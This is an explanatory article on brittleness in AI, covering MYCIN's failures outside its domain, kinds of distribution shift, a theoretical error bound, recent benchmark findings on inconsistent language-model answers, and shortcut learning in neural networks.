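# Brittleness in AI: why narrow systems fail to get oriented in new situations

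## What brittleness means and where the term came from

In artificial intelligence, brittleness is a sharp loss of performance in situations that a system wasn't built or trained for but that a person could handle. The term applies mostly to narrow systems, which are designed for one kind of task, such as approving loans or diagnosing infections. A narrow system may match specialists at its task and still fail on a similar case that a layman would find easy. AI researchers were using the word in this sense by the early 1980s, to explain why programs with expert-level medical knowledge could give absurd advice. It is now also used for systems that work on quite different principles.

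John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI, gave a clear example of the problem in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. If a user told it that a patient had the cholera bacterium in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills through loss of fluid, often within days, and the patient would most likely be dead long before the two weeks were up. Any doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea, but MYCIN left this out without indicating that its advice was incomplete.

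McCarthy called programs of this kind brittle, meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognize their own limitations. Later writers mostly use the word for the resulting failure, but it still implies that a program does not recognize its limitations.

### How an expert system reached its answer

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that holds specialists' knowledge of one field in explicit form and applies it to individual cases. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the team's book about the project, describes two main parts: a knowledge base, which stores facts and rules about the subject, and an inference engine, which is a general procedure for applying them. A typical rule has the form "if there is evidence that A and B are true, conclude that there is evidence that C is true". Programmers wrote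 such rules by asking specialists how they reached their decisions.

The engine can chain rules in either direction. Given the fact A and the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", it can work forward to C. MYCIN mostly worked backward. It started from a goal, such as identifying the organism causing the infection, found the rules whose conclusions were relevant to that goal, and checked their conditions. A condition that depended on another rule became a new goal, and the program prompted the doctor for any facts it needed about the patient. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions. Most rules carried a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion, and the program combined these numbers before choosing drugs to cover the most likely organisms. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same book, the knowledge base eventually held 450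 rules, about 1,000 additional facts and a fixed list of 120 organisms.

Within those bounds, MYCIN was very good. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases from MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, three less senior people and the doctors who had treated the patients, whose prescriptions were taken from the records. Eight specialists from other institutions rated the prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members, the best of whom reached 62.5%. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases is a small sample, but a larger sample of the same kind would not have helped much in assessing brittleness. Every patient had meningitis, so the test measured MYCIN's competence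 within its field and could not show where that competence ended.

McCarthy offered the cholera case only as an example of a program that does not know its limitations, but his separate account of MYCIN's ontology, the set of things its variables could stand for, suggests an explanation. The variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for illness or death. A rule acted only when its conditions matched the stored data, and no condition could mention a patient who dies on the third day, so no rule could block the recommendation. The inference engine detected no problem because it had an organism it could identify and a drug that works against that organism.

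MYCIN could admit ignorance in two ways. If a doctor typed the name of a bacterium missing from its vocabulary, such as the one behind Legionnaires' disease, which medicine came to understand only after the program was finished, it replied "unrecognized response". *Research on Expert Systems* (Buchanan, 1981) reported that when too many facts about a patient were missing, MYCIN also told the user that nobody could draw a reliable conclusion from what it had. Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's designers, is right that this was more than many programs of the time could do. But these safeguards detected only unrecognized words and missing answers. The cholera case contained neither, and MYCIN had no way to detect that it lacked a concept it needed.

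McCarthy found another gap by telling MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a fetus. The program accepted this even though it had a rule, also printed in *Major Lessons from This Work*, that if a patient is male, the patient is not pregnant. Evidently nothing linked amniotic fluid to pregnancy, and nobody had thought to write that link down because no doctor would need to be told.

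MYCIN's builders called this input malicious, with some justification, because they had designed the program for a cooperative and knowledgeable user. McCarthy himself granted that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as the user supplied it. That is a fair defence of MYCIN as a tool for doctors, but the program is still brittle, because it relies on the doctor to notice when a case is beyond its abilities.

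The team never tried MYCIN on hospital wards and shelved its infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978. People blamed its lack of practical use on expensive computers, tedious typing and thin coverage, as well as brittleness. When McCarthy asked specialists whether MYCIN was fit to sell to doctors, some thought it would be if someone kept its database current. Others thought it was nowhere near usable because it had no way to detect when a case was beyond its limits.

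### One of two obstacles to large programs

MYCIN was typical of expert systems. In 1981, Buchanan listed "little knowledge of own scope and limitations" among their general characteristics, alongside the narrowness of their domains. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that such systems often succeeded because of their narrow focus. That focus was also the source of their weakness, so researchers who wanted larger and more general programs could not simply build more of what had worked.

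Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, applied this to the whole field. They argued that two things had always limited the building of large programs. One was brittleness on problems the builders had not foreseen, for which they quoted McCarthy's definition. The other was the amount of human labour involved, known in the field as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Buchanan gives some figures for this labour. The AI researcher Donald Michie estimated that the knowledge base of one of his systems grew by about two debugged rules a week, and MYCIN's rate was comparable. INTERNIST, a program that covered about 500 diseases, had taken a senior physician and his colleagues more than ten years.

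The two obstacles make each other worse. A programmer can repair a gap by writing another rule, but each rule takes a lot of work, and nobody thinks to write rules for situations they haven't foreseen. Lenat and colleagues noted that people, unlike these programs, fall back on increasingly general knowledge when their expertise runs out. They proposed to give programs the same resource through Cyc, an enormous store of everyday knowledge that its builders would enter largely by hand.

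Two years later, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) offered an explanation of why narrow programs looked so impressive. They estimated that many useful tasks are restricted enough for between 50 and 1,000 if-then rules to bring a program up to the level of a typical practitioner. A program can therefore become competent with fairly little effort and almost no knowledge of anything else. They pictured this competence as a high plateau with a precipice at its edge. Human competence has an edge too, but the plateau is much broader and the ground falls away more gently. An engineer repairing an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics and, if that fails, on what anybody would try with a broken device, such as switching it off and on again.

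The same paper contains an early version of what became a standard illustration. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program that examines an old car, finds reddish spots and diagnoses measles. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), a paper from the company that develops Cyc, tells the story as a short dialogue about a 1969 Chevrolet, in which the program asks whether there are more spots on the trunk than elsewhere. Neither version names the program, so the story is safer to treat as an illustration than as a test result. The 2006 paper also describes a loan program that approves an eighteen-year-old applicant who has held the same job for twenty years. The car is outside the medical program's subject, but the loan applicant is an ordinary customer whose form probably contains a typing error. Evidently, a system can meet situations its makers didn't plan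 for even within its own subject.

John Holland, the computer scientist who invented genetic algorithms, started from the same complaint but proposed a different solution. His 1986 chapter "Escaping Brittleness" discusses the possibilities of general-purpose learning algorithms in rule-based systems. Holland thought that if rules written by people fail in situations those people didn't foresee, the program should produce and revise its own rules.

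Holland's design, the classifier system, keeps a large population of simple condition-action rules and applies them in parallel to short coded messages about the current situation. Each rule has a numerical strength, which rises when the rule contributes to an action that earns a reward. Some of the credit also passes back to rules that acted earlier and set up the success. A genetic algorithm then creates new rules by recombining parts of strong ones, and these replace weak rules. Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems* takes as its motto a passage from *Induction*, a book Holland and three colleagues published in the same year. According to the passage, such mechanisms make learning possible without the brittleness of most expert systems. The passage describes the aim of the design and doesn't report any test showing that a classifier system could cope with situations far from its experience.

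### From written rules to learned ones

The field did adopt learning, though mostly by a different route from Holland's. In machine learning, programmers supply examples, called training data, and an algorithm that adjusts the system until it does well on them, rather than writing the rules that connect a situation to an answer. A system's training domain is the range of situations that its training data represent. For an expert system, the equivalent is the range of situations that its rules cover.

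Training usually adjusts a neural network, a mathematical function made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function to the next layer. Training changes the weights a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces the error on the examples. A large network has billions of weights. In most systems they stay fixed once training ends, which differs considerably from Holland's plan, in which the rules would keep changing while the system was at work.

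Some systems, like Holland's, learn from the results of their own actions. This is called reinforcement learning. The system tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely in future. A language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Developers usually train it further, often with reinforcement learning, to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is any system that acts, observes the result and acts again. A language model can serve as an agent when the software around it carries out the actions it outputs and feeds back the results.

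A representation is the set of objects, properties and relations that a system uses to describe a situation. MYCIN's was a list that anybody could read, so McCarthy could see that it did not include death. In a neural network, the representation consists of the numbers that pass between the layers. No programmer chooses what these numbers stand for, and it is hard to find out afterwards.

The term also fits newer systems. Lenat (2019), in *The Promise and Limitations of AI*, divided AI into statistical and logic-based systems and called both brittle. *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a column in Communications of the ACM, mentions road-sign recognizers that mistake a stop sign with bird droppings on it for a speed-limit sign, and argues that a neural network cannot detect that someone is using it outside the context of its training. The column is unreliable on how capable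 these systems can become. It claims that no expert system reached expert level, but the blind trial of MYCIN contradicts this, and its prediction that neural networks were unlikely to do so now looks wrong. These errors do not undermine its point about context, because an expert-level system can still be brittle.

A network that sorts images into a fixed set of categories computes a score zᵢ for each category i. It typically turns the scores into probabilities by dividing exp(zᵢ) by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores, so the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows. If the only categories are skin diseases, the network will divide all the probability among skin diseases even when the picture shows a rusty Chevrolet. Engineers can add a "none of these" category or a separate check for unusual inputs, and a language model can output "I don't know". But these responses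 also depend on training or on somebody's foresight, so they can fail on an unfamiliar case for the same reasons as the answer itself. Systems built from written rules and trained networks both give answers in the same form whether or not a case is within the range they can handle.

MYCIN's failure in the cholera case has several possible explanations. The program may have lacked knowledge, namely the fact that untreated cholera kills within days. If so, more facts or more training data should widen the range of cases a system can handle until its limits hardly matter. Or it may have lacked the right representation, in which case nobody could have added that fact, because the program had no way to describe a death or the time before it. MYCIN's builders admitted in *Major Lessons from This Work* that they were always tempted to add rules before rethinking the framework the rules were written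 in.

MYCIN's more serious fault may have been its failure to warn that it lacked the relevant knowledge. A program that monitored itself well enough to stop and call for a doctor would have done no harm, even if it knew nothing about cholera. Another view is that MYCIN lacked the ability to learn on the spot. A doctor who meets an unknown disease also starts out ignorant, but she watches the patient, tries something and changes course. Doing so involves getting oriented, which means working out what is there in an unfamiliar situation, what one's actions do, what the goal is, and whether one has understood. It matters in practice whether brittleness is a problem of knowledge, representation, self-monitoring or learning on the spot, because a remedy for one may not fix the others.

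## What counts as leaving the training domain

Anyone who wanted to know where MYCIN's competence ended could read its rules and its list of organisms. A trained network has no such list, so researchers compare the examples it was trained on with the cases it handles in use. They call a statistical difference between the two a distribution shift. Distribution shifts can take several forms, and a system that withstands one may fail under another.

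### How inputs, answers and rules can change

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on its office staff's mail, which people have labeled as spam or legitimate, and then installs it for somebody else. If x is a message and y is its correct label, then P(x) is how often each kind of message appears, P(y) is the share of spam, and P(y | x) is the probability that a message with a given content is spam. P(x | y) is the probability of finding that content among spam, or among legitimate mail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defines the main kinds of shift by which of these quantities change and which stay the same.

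Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. The new user works in construction and gets mail about scaffolding instead of insurance, but a reader would separate spam from legitimate mail by the same standard as before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night.

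Under label shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, half of the office mail might have been spam, but only one in twenty of the new user's messages is, because few spammers have found the address. Spam looks the same as before, but a given piece of evidence is now a weaker sign of it. Suppose a phrase occurs in 30% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. In the office, a message containing it is spam with probability 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.005), or about 97%. For the new user, the probability is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.0095), or about 61%. A filter that still treats the phrase as near-proof of spam will misclassify about four in ten of the new user's messages that contain it.

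Under concept shift, P(y | x) changes. The office staff kept newsletters and the new user regards them as spam, so the same message now has a different correct label. In a medical example from *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), radiologists after 2020 might label a certain patchy pattern on a chest X-ray as COVID-19 pneumonia, where they would once have called it bacterial. Label shift also changes P(y | x), as the arithmetic above shows, so keeping the categories apart requires stricter definitions. The taxonomy described in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) counts a change as concept shift if P(x) stays the same while P(y | x) changes, or if P(y) stays the same while P(x | y) changes. It classes mixtures that fit no category as "other shift".

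Finally, the task itself can be new. If the user wants messages ranked by urgency, neither of the filter's two answers helps. A milder case is a new category within an old task, such as a kind of message that is neither spam nor legitimate by earlier standards. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this semantic shift, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) classifies it as "concept/semantic shift", so readers need to check what a writer means by "concept shift".

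The categories also overlap in practice, because the kind of departure a system faces depends partly on how it represents its inputs. Suppose the new user is a pharmacist, whose legitimate mail is full of drug names that nearly always indicated spam in the office. A person who reads a whole message can recognize an order confirmation. The standard for spam hasn't changed, so this is covariate shift. But if the filter represents a message only as a list of its words, the same list can come from an advertisement in the office and from an order at the pharmacy. For the filter, the rule linking inputs to answers has then changed. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* makes the general point that simplifying the inputs can destroy the condition that defines covariate shift.

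A developer cannot always tell which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, data alone are not enough to distinguish covariate shift from label shift. For example, if a phrase becomes more common in unlabelled mail, there may be more spam, or people may be using the phrase more.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that P(y | x) is defined in the old domain only for inputs that can occur there. If the office never received mail in Finnish and the new user receives little else, the office data are compatible with any rule for Finnish mail, so the question of whether the rule has changed has no answer. Chen and Xia get around this problem by matching each new input with old inputs close to it and comparing their labels. This makes concept shift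 measurable again, but the result depends on how distance between inputs is measured, and it may be hard to tell which old inputs are close to a very unfamiliar one.

For large language models, it is hard even to establish that an input is outside the training data, because the data include so much of what people have written. To guarantee new inputs, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then fed it stories with typos, a method that has no equivalent for commercial models.

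### A ceiling on the error in a new domain

The best-known theoretical result on the subject gives a limit to how badly a system can do after a shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered classifiers that give one of two answers, as a spam filter does. They proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is the filter, ε_S(h) is its error rate on the old domain (the source), and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the new one (the target). The divergence d measures how much the two domains differ in ways that filters of this design can detect. It is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of such filters, between how often the two filters classify old mail differently from each other and how often they do so on new mail. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of old-mail and new-mail error rates that any single filter of this design can achieve.

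Suppose the office filter is wrong on 5% of office mail. Two filters of the same design disagree on 10% of office mail and 40% of the pharmacist's. No other pair has a wider gap, so ½d is 0.30. Some filter is wrong on only 1% of each kind of mail, so λ is 0.02. The office filter's error rate on the pharmacist's mail is then at most 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.37.

The proof compares the office filter with the one that is good at both kinds of mail. On office mail, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most 5% + 1% = 6% of the time. On the pharmacist's mail, they may disagree up to 30 percentage points more often, so at most 36% of the time. The good filter is wrong on 1% of that mail, so the office filter is wrong on at most 37% of it.

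This is only an upper limit, so the filter's real error rate on the new mail might be 37% or 4%. That rate is also an average, so all the errors could fall on the one kind of message that the pharmacist most needs to see. And the limit can be too high to be useful. A large neural network is so flexible that two versions of it might agree on all the old inputs and disagree on all the new ones. Then ½d is 1, and the theorem's upper limit on the error is above 100%.

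Developers also cannot calculate λ without labels from the new domain. They can estimate the divergence from unlabelled messages, and the full theorem includes an allowance for sample size. Roughly, they train a second classifier to tell old mail from new, and if it can hardly do so, the divergence is small. But they usually assume that λ is small, which here means assuming that different users largely agree on what spam is. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged that if λ is large, no classifier of the chosen design does well on both domains, so training on the old one alone cannot be expected to produce a good result on the new one.

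Even so, λ helps distinguish between explanations of brittleness. Suppose a filter fails on the pharmacist's mail and a person would not. If λ is small, a filter of the same design could have handled both users, but training produced a different one, perhaps because it relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but isn't what makes it right. If λ is large, the design probably cannot express the distinction the person is using. MYCIN had this problem because it had no way to represent death.

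### New to the system or new to its makers

Statistical distance doesn't measure how much a system had to work out for itself. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a scale for this in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". The lowest level covers programs that face no novelty, such as one for noughts and crosses that has worked through every possible position. The next is local generalization, or robustness, which means handling new cases of a known task when the training examples cover it densely. A spam filter that does well on next week's office mail is an example. Broad generalization, or flexibility, means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. Chollet's examples include a robot that can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization means handling entirely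 new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before, and his only clear example was living things, above all people.

Much of what people call brittleness comes from expecting flexibility from a system that is only robust. The filter's developers tested it on office mail that wasn't in its training data, got a good result, and took this as evidence that the filter would also work for the pharmacist.

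Chollet also distinguished two kinds of generalization by whom a situation is new to. System-centric generalization means handling cases the system itself has not met, and developer-aware generalization means handling cases that neither the system nor its developers have met. Every patient was new to MYCIN, but its designers had expected patients of that kind and written rules for them, so its good advice on meningitis reflected their foresight. They had not prepared it for the cholera patient. Chollet wanted the stricter, developer-aware standard because developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a given task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, and its score there is no guide to how it would do on anything else. He designed the ARC puzzles, discussed in a later section, with this in mind.

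A question may look new to a language model's developers even though the training text contained many near-copies of it, because no developer has read all of that text. A correct answer to an odd question is therefore weaker evidence of flexibility than it seems.

A system may answer correctly because its designers anticipated the case or because it can adapt to new ones. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants the system to work, but it matters for predicting what will happen next time, because a long list of prepared cases gives little reason to expect success on one that nobody prepared for.

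### Narrowness, ordinary error and deliberate attack

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), automation researcher Mary "Missy" Cummings gives an often-repeated definition of brittleness, which occurs when an algorithm "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Her examples are speech software that recognizes a sentence from a New Yorker but not the same sentence from someone in Appalachia, and driverless cars that lose lane markings under patches of snow or cannot read a sign behind a branch.

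The examples are good, but the definition is too wide. A chess program that cannot adapt to driving a car is narrow rather than brittle, because it has no driving performance to lose and doesn't produce bad steering that somebody might mistake for good. It would be brittle if it played brilliantly on the usual board but gave away its queen after a small rule change that a club player would adjust to in a minute.

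David Woods, who studies how complex systems fail, described brittleness in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018) as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system beyond its boundaries. Every system has boundaries because resources are finite, and Woods emphasized how performance changes as a system crosses them. This is close to the plateau and precipice that Lenat and Feigenbaum described, and it explains why the definition at the start of the previous section requires a sharp loss. The definition also needs the comparison with a person, because some situations are hard for anyone. A filter is not brittle just because it fails on messages that even their recipient cannot classify.

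Ordinary error is the error a system makes when nothing has shifted, such as the office filter's 5% error rate on office mail. Brittleness concerns the difference between that rate and the rate after a change. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run an agent on a set of tasks, run it again after rewording the instructions or reordering the fields in a database, and divide the second accuracy by the first. A ratio of 1 means that the change did no harm, though an agent with that score can still be wrong half the time.

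Inputs crafted to cause a failure are harder to classify. Cummings discusses them together with snow and branches, and mentions that researchers made a vision system read a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit by putting four black and white stickers on it. Rabanser and colleagues leave such attacks out and consider only natural variation and accidental faults. A person would cope with the stickers as easily as with the branch, so weakness to attacks and weakness to natural variation are at least somewhat related. But they call for different evidence. An attacker searches for the worst input he can find, and his success proves only that such an input exists. It doesn't show how often the system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail, which may be hardly ever, even if any competent attacker can defeat it.

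### Missiles seen from above

In December 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program had worked well on data from one sensor, which viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When the testers gave it data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said. The main account of the test is Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

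The 90% figure was the program's own confidence during the test it did badly on, not its accuracy before the change. Simpson said only that the program performed well under the original conditions, so his account doesn't show how far its accuracy fell. It also doesn't show what caused the fall, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. The change of angle looks like covariate shift, since a missile seen from above is still a missile. Going from one target to several may also have changed the task.

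Most of the definition still fits. Performance was good and then very poor, the new conditions were ones the program would obviously meet in use, and its confidence did not reveal the drop. The comparison with people is the weak point, because Defense One mentions no human test on the same data, though a trained image analyst would probably have recognized the missiles from overhead. Simpson's explanation was that "we fed it the wrong training data", and Cummings, whom Defense One also quoted, agreed that too many images from one vantage point produce this result. She has compared the obvious remedy, collecting more images, to plugging a dyke with a finger, because each new sensor and each new set of conditions needs its own data, and photographs of other countries' missiles are hard to get.

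### Inconsistent answers to easy questions

Five years later, the puzzling failures are of a different kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tested 18 recent language models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the same logic. The team kept a family only if at least three of four people solved the original. Each model answered every question six times.

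The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% under a much stricter standard, in which a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, 16 correct answers in all. An AI judge attributed 73% of all the models' wrong answers to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, and a second judge put the figure at 72%. More reasoning helped far less with vision than with other kinds of question. Raising the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from low to high increased its strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

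Whether inconsistency counts as brittleness depends on the kind of inconsistency. Software for running language models usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next. This is ordinary error, because the situation hasn't changed and the system therefore hasn't left its training domain. Rabanser and colleagues classify such variation under consistency, which they treat separately from robustness to changed conditions.

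But random variation accounts for only about half of the shortfall across the 18 models, and for almost none of it in the best one. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have passed about 70% of the families (0.978^16). It passed 92%, because its errors were concentrated on about 2% of the questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. Among the 12 best models, most families in which a model made any errors contained exactly one question it got wrong, and it answered the other three correctly on all six tries. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Failing when a picture is rearranged, without any change in what it takes to answer, looks much more like brittleness.

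These failures still look more like small gaps within the training domain than the result of leaving it. The original question was the hardest of its family about as often as chance would predict, so there is no sign that the variants were further from the training data than the originals. Some of the failures probably just reflect a weak skill. A model that miscounts overlapping keys on a ring may be poor at counting overlapping things everywhere. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions designed to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses, which suggests that the problem with vision is general.

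The clearest cases of brittleness in *Humanity's First Exam* are the 8% of wrong answers in which the model gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle even though the question had changed a crucial detail, or went along with a false premise. In these cases, both the familiar situation and the change from it can be identified, and the model responded as if it were still in the familiar situation.

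People also did less well by comparison than the title implies. Individual human testers working without tools were right 91% of the time on the original questions, which is below the best models' single-try score. People did best on vision and worst on logic and arithmetic, while the models did the reverse. Nobody tested whether people could give 16 correct answers in a row, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. The team kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, which makes the exam somewhat like a deliberate attack. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the questions were not aimed at them in particular, but the scores still cannot show how often a model fails on the easy questions people ask every day.

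When the models failed, their answers seldom included any warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so even when a model expressed doubt, users may not have learned much from it.

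## Why accurate systems rely on features that fail elsewhere

When given a well-known puzzle with one crucial detail changed, some of the models in *Humanity's First Exam* gave the answer to the original. In their training text, the familiar wording and the familiar answer presumably appeared together almost every time, so the models could use the wording as a shortcut to the answer. A network that relies on such a shortcut can do extremely well on every test drawn from its training domain and then fail as soon as the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

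In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the stars and moons appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify them by position rather than shape.

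Most people would sort these pictures of stars and moons by shape, but a system could classify every training picture correctly by position alone. It could also do so by size alone, because the moons were smaller than the stars.

### How the easier feature wins

A simplified calculation shows why training can favour the wrong feature. Suppose a network has to distinguish photographs of cows and camels, and every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. The network receives two signals. The shape signal s is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The background signal g is +3 for grass and −3 for sand, and is larger because the background fills most of the picture and is easy to detect. The network computes the score a·s + b·g, and training adjusts the weights a and b to bring the score close to +1 for cows and −1 for camels.

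Both weights start at 0. After each picture, the learning rule changes each weight by a small constant times the error (the target minus the score) times the signal that the weight multiplies. For a cow, the signals are 1 and 3, so b rises three times as much as a. Camels produce the same changes, because the error and both signals all switch sign. The weights grow until a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. Every cow in the training set then scores 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 and every camel scores −1, so the error is zero and learning stops.

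A cow on a beach scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the network labels it a camel. The network learned something about shape, but gave it only a tenth of the weight it would need to produce the correct score alone. During training, the background removed most of the error, so little was left to increase the weight on shape.

Geirhos and colleagues describe similar pressures in real networks, which are far more complicated. Under the usual training objective, a classifier tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual way of adjusting its weights favours simple functions. A person may not find the same functions simple. Many image classifiers, for example, rely more on texture than on outline, so they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

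The same paper describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scans. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could use the hospital to make a reasonably good guess without much information about the patient's lungs.

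More data would help only if it included cases in which the two features disagree. In the cow example, a million more cows on grass would not change the weights. But a single cow on a beach would add the requirement that a − 3b = 1, and only a = 1 and b = 0 would then fit every picture. Geirhos and colleagues found that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts, because objects tend to appear in their usual surroundings.

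Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, despite their poor colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint. The story is only an anecdote, which the paper credits to a personal communication. A student who memorizes a chapter for a multiple-choice exam does much the same thing.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

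The weights 0.1 and 0.3 are only one solution to the cow problem. Any weights for which a + 3b = 1 give perfect scores on the training pictures, and the starting weights determine which solution training reaches. Starting from a = 0.6 and b = −0.2, the same learning rule leads to a = 0.7 and b = 0.1. The cow on the beach then scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is correct. The two networks have the same design, training pictures and test score, but they classify every cow on sand differently. Since developers normally start from random weights, which network they get may depend on chance.

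D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different systems that do equally well on new cases from the training domain. To test for this, they trained networks several times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random steps. They then ran stress tests, which use specially chosen inputs to check for a particular behaviour. A stress test might add noise to images, compare results for different groups of patients, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes when it shouldn't.

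D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every application they examined, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' health records. Networks with nearly the same score on the ordinary test performed differently on the stress tests. This variation is evidence that the training data did not force the networks to use a shortcut, because then they should all have failed in the same way.

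Sometimes a system must rely on a feature that fails elsewhere to be as accurate as possible on its data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. A surgeon's judgement may reflect information that isn't in the photograph, so the most accurate system for those photographs has to use the ink. A network that ignored the ink would get a lower test score but would be more useful for patients no surgeon had examined yet.

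The two situations need different remedies. With the ink marks, developers have to change the data or accept a lower score. With underspecification, a better network with an equally good score exists, but developers need something other than the score to find it. D'Amour and colleagues found that steering training towards the desired behaviour need not reduce the ordinary score, but developers must first know which behaviour to test for. Stress tests therefore share MYCIN's problem, because they cover only the changes that somebody thought of.

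### The network that never wrote a final 1

*Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) describes an example simple enough to trace to individual weights. The psychologist Gary Marcus trained networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 numbers learned to do so. Another, trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, did not copy the final 1 of odd numbers. Given ten ones, for example, it returned nine ones and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, or the number of units and layers between input and output made no difference. When Marcus informally gave adults a five-digit version, they consistently copied the final 1.

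The networks learned by back-propagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. For a weight from unit a to output unit j, the rule is

change in weight = η × δⱼ × xₐ, where δⱼ = (tⱼ − oⱼ) × oⱼ × (1 − oⱼ)

Here η is the learning rate, xₐ is the activity of unit a, oⱼ is the output and tⱼ is the target, meaning the correct output.

In a five-digit version with no layers between input and output, the unit that produces the last digit adds a constant c to the five input digits, each multiplied by its weight, w₁ to w₅. It turns the sum z into an output between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). In this example, c and all the weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 1. For the first input, 30 (11110 in binary), the sum is 0, so the output is 0.5. The target is 0, so δ is −0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125. The constant and the first four weights each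 fall by 0.125, and the output for 30 drops to about 0.35. The fifth weight doesn't change, because its update is multiplied by its input digit, which is 0.

In every later example, the target for the last digit is 0 and the output is above 0, so δ is negative. The constant falls each time, and each of the first four weights falls whenever its digit is 1, but the fifth weight never changes. If the constant and the first four weights have all reached −2, the sum for 31, or 11111, is −10, and the output is below 0.0001. The fifth weight would have to be above 10 for the output to round to 1, but it is still 0.

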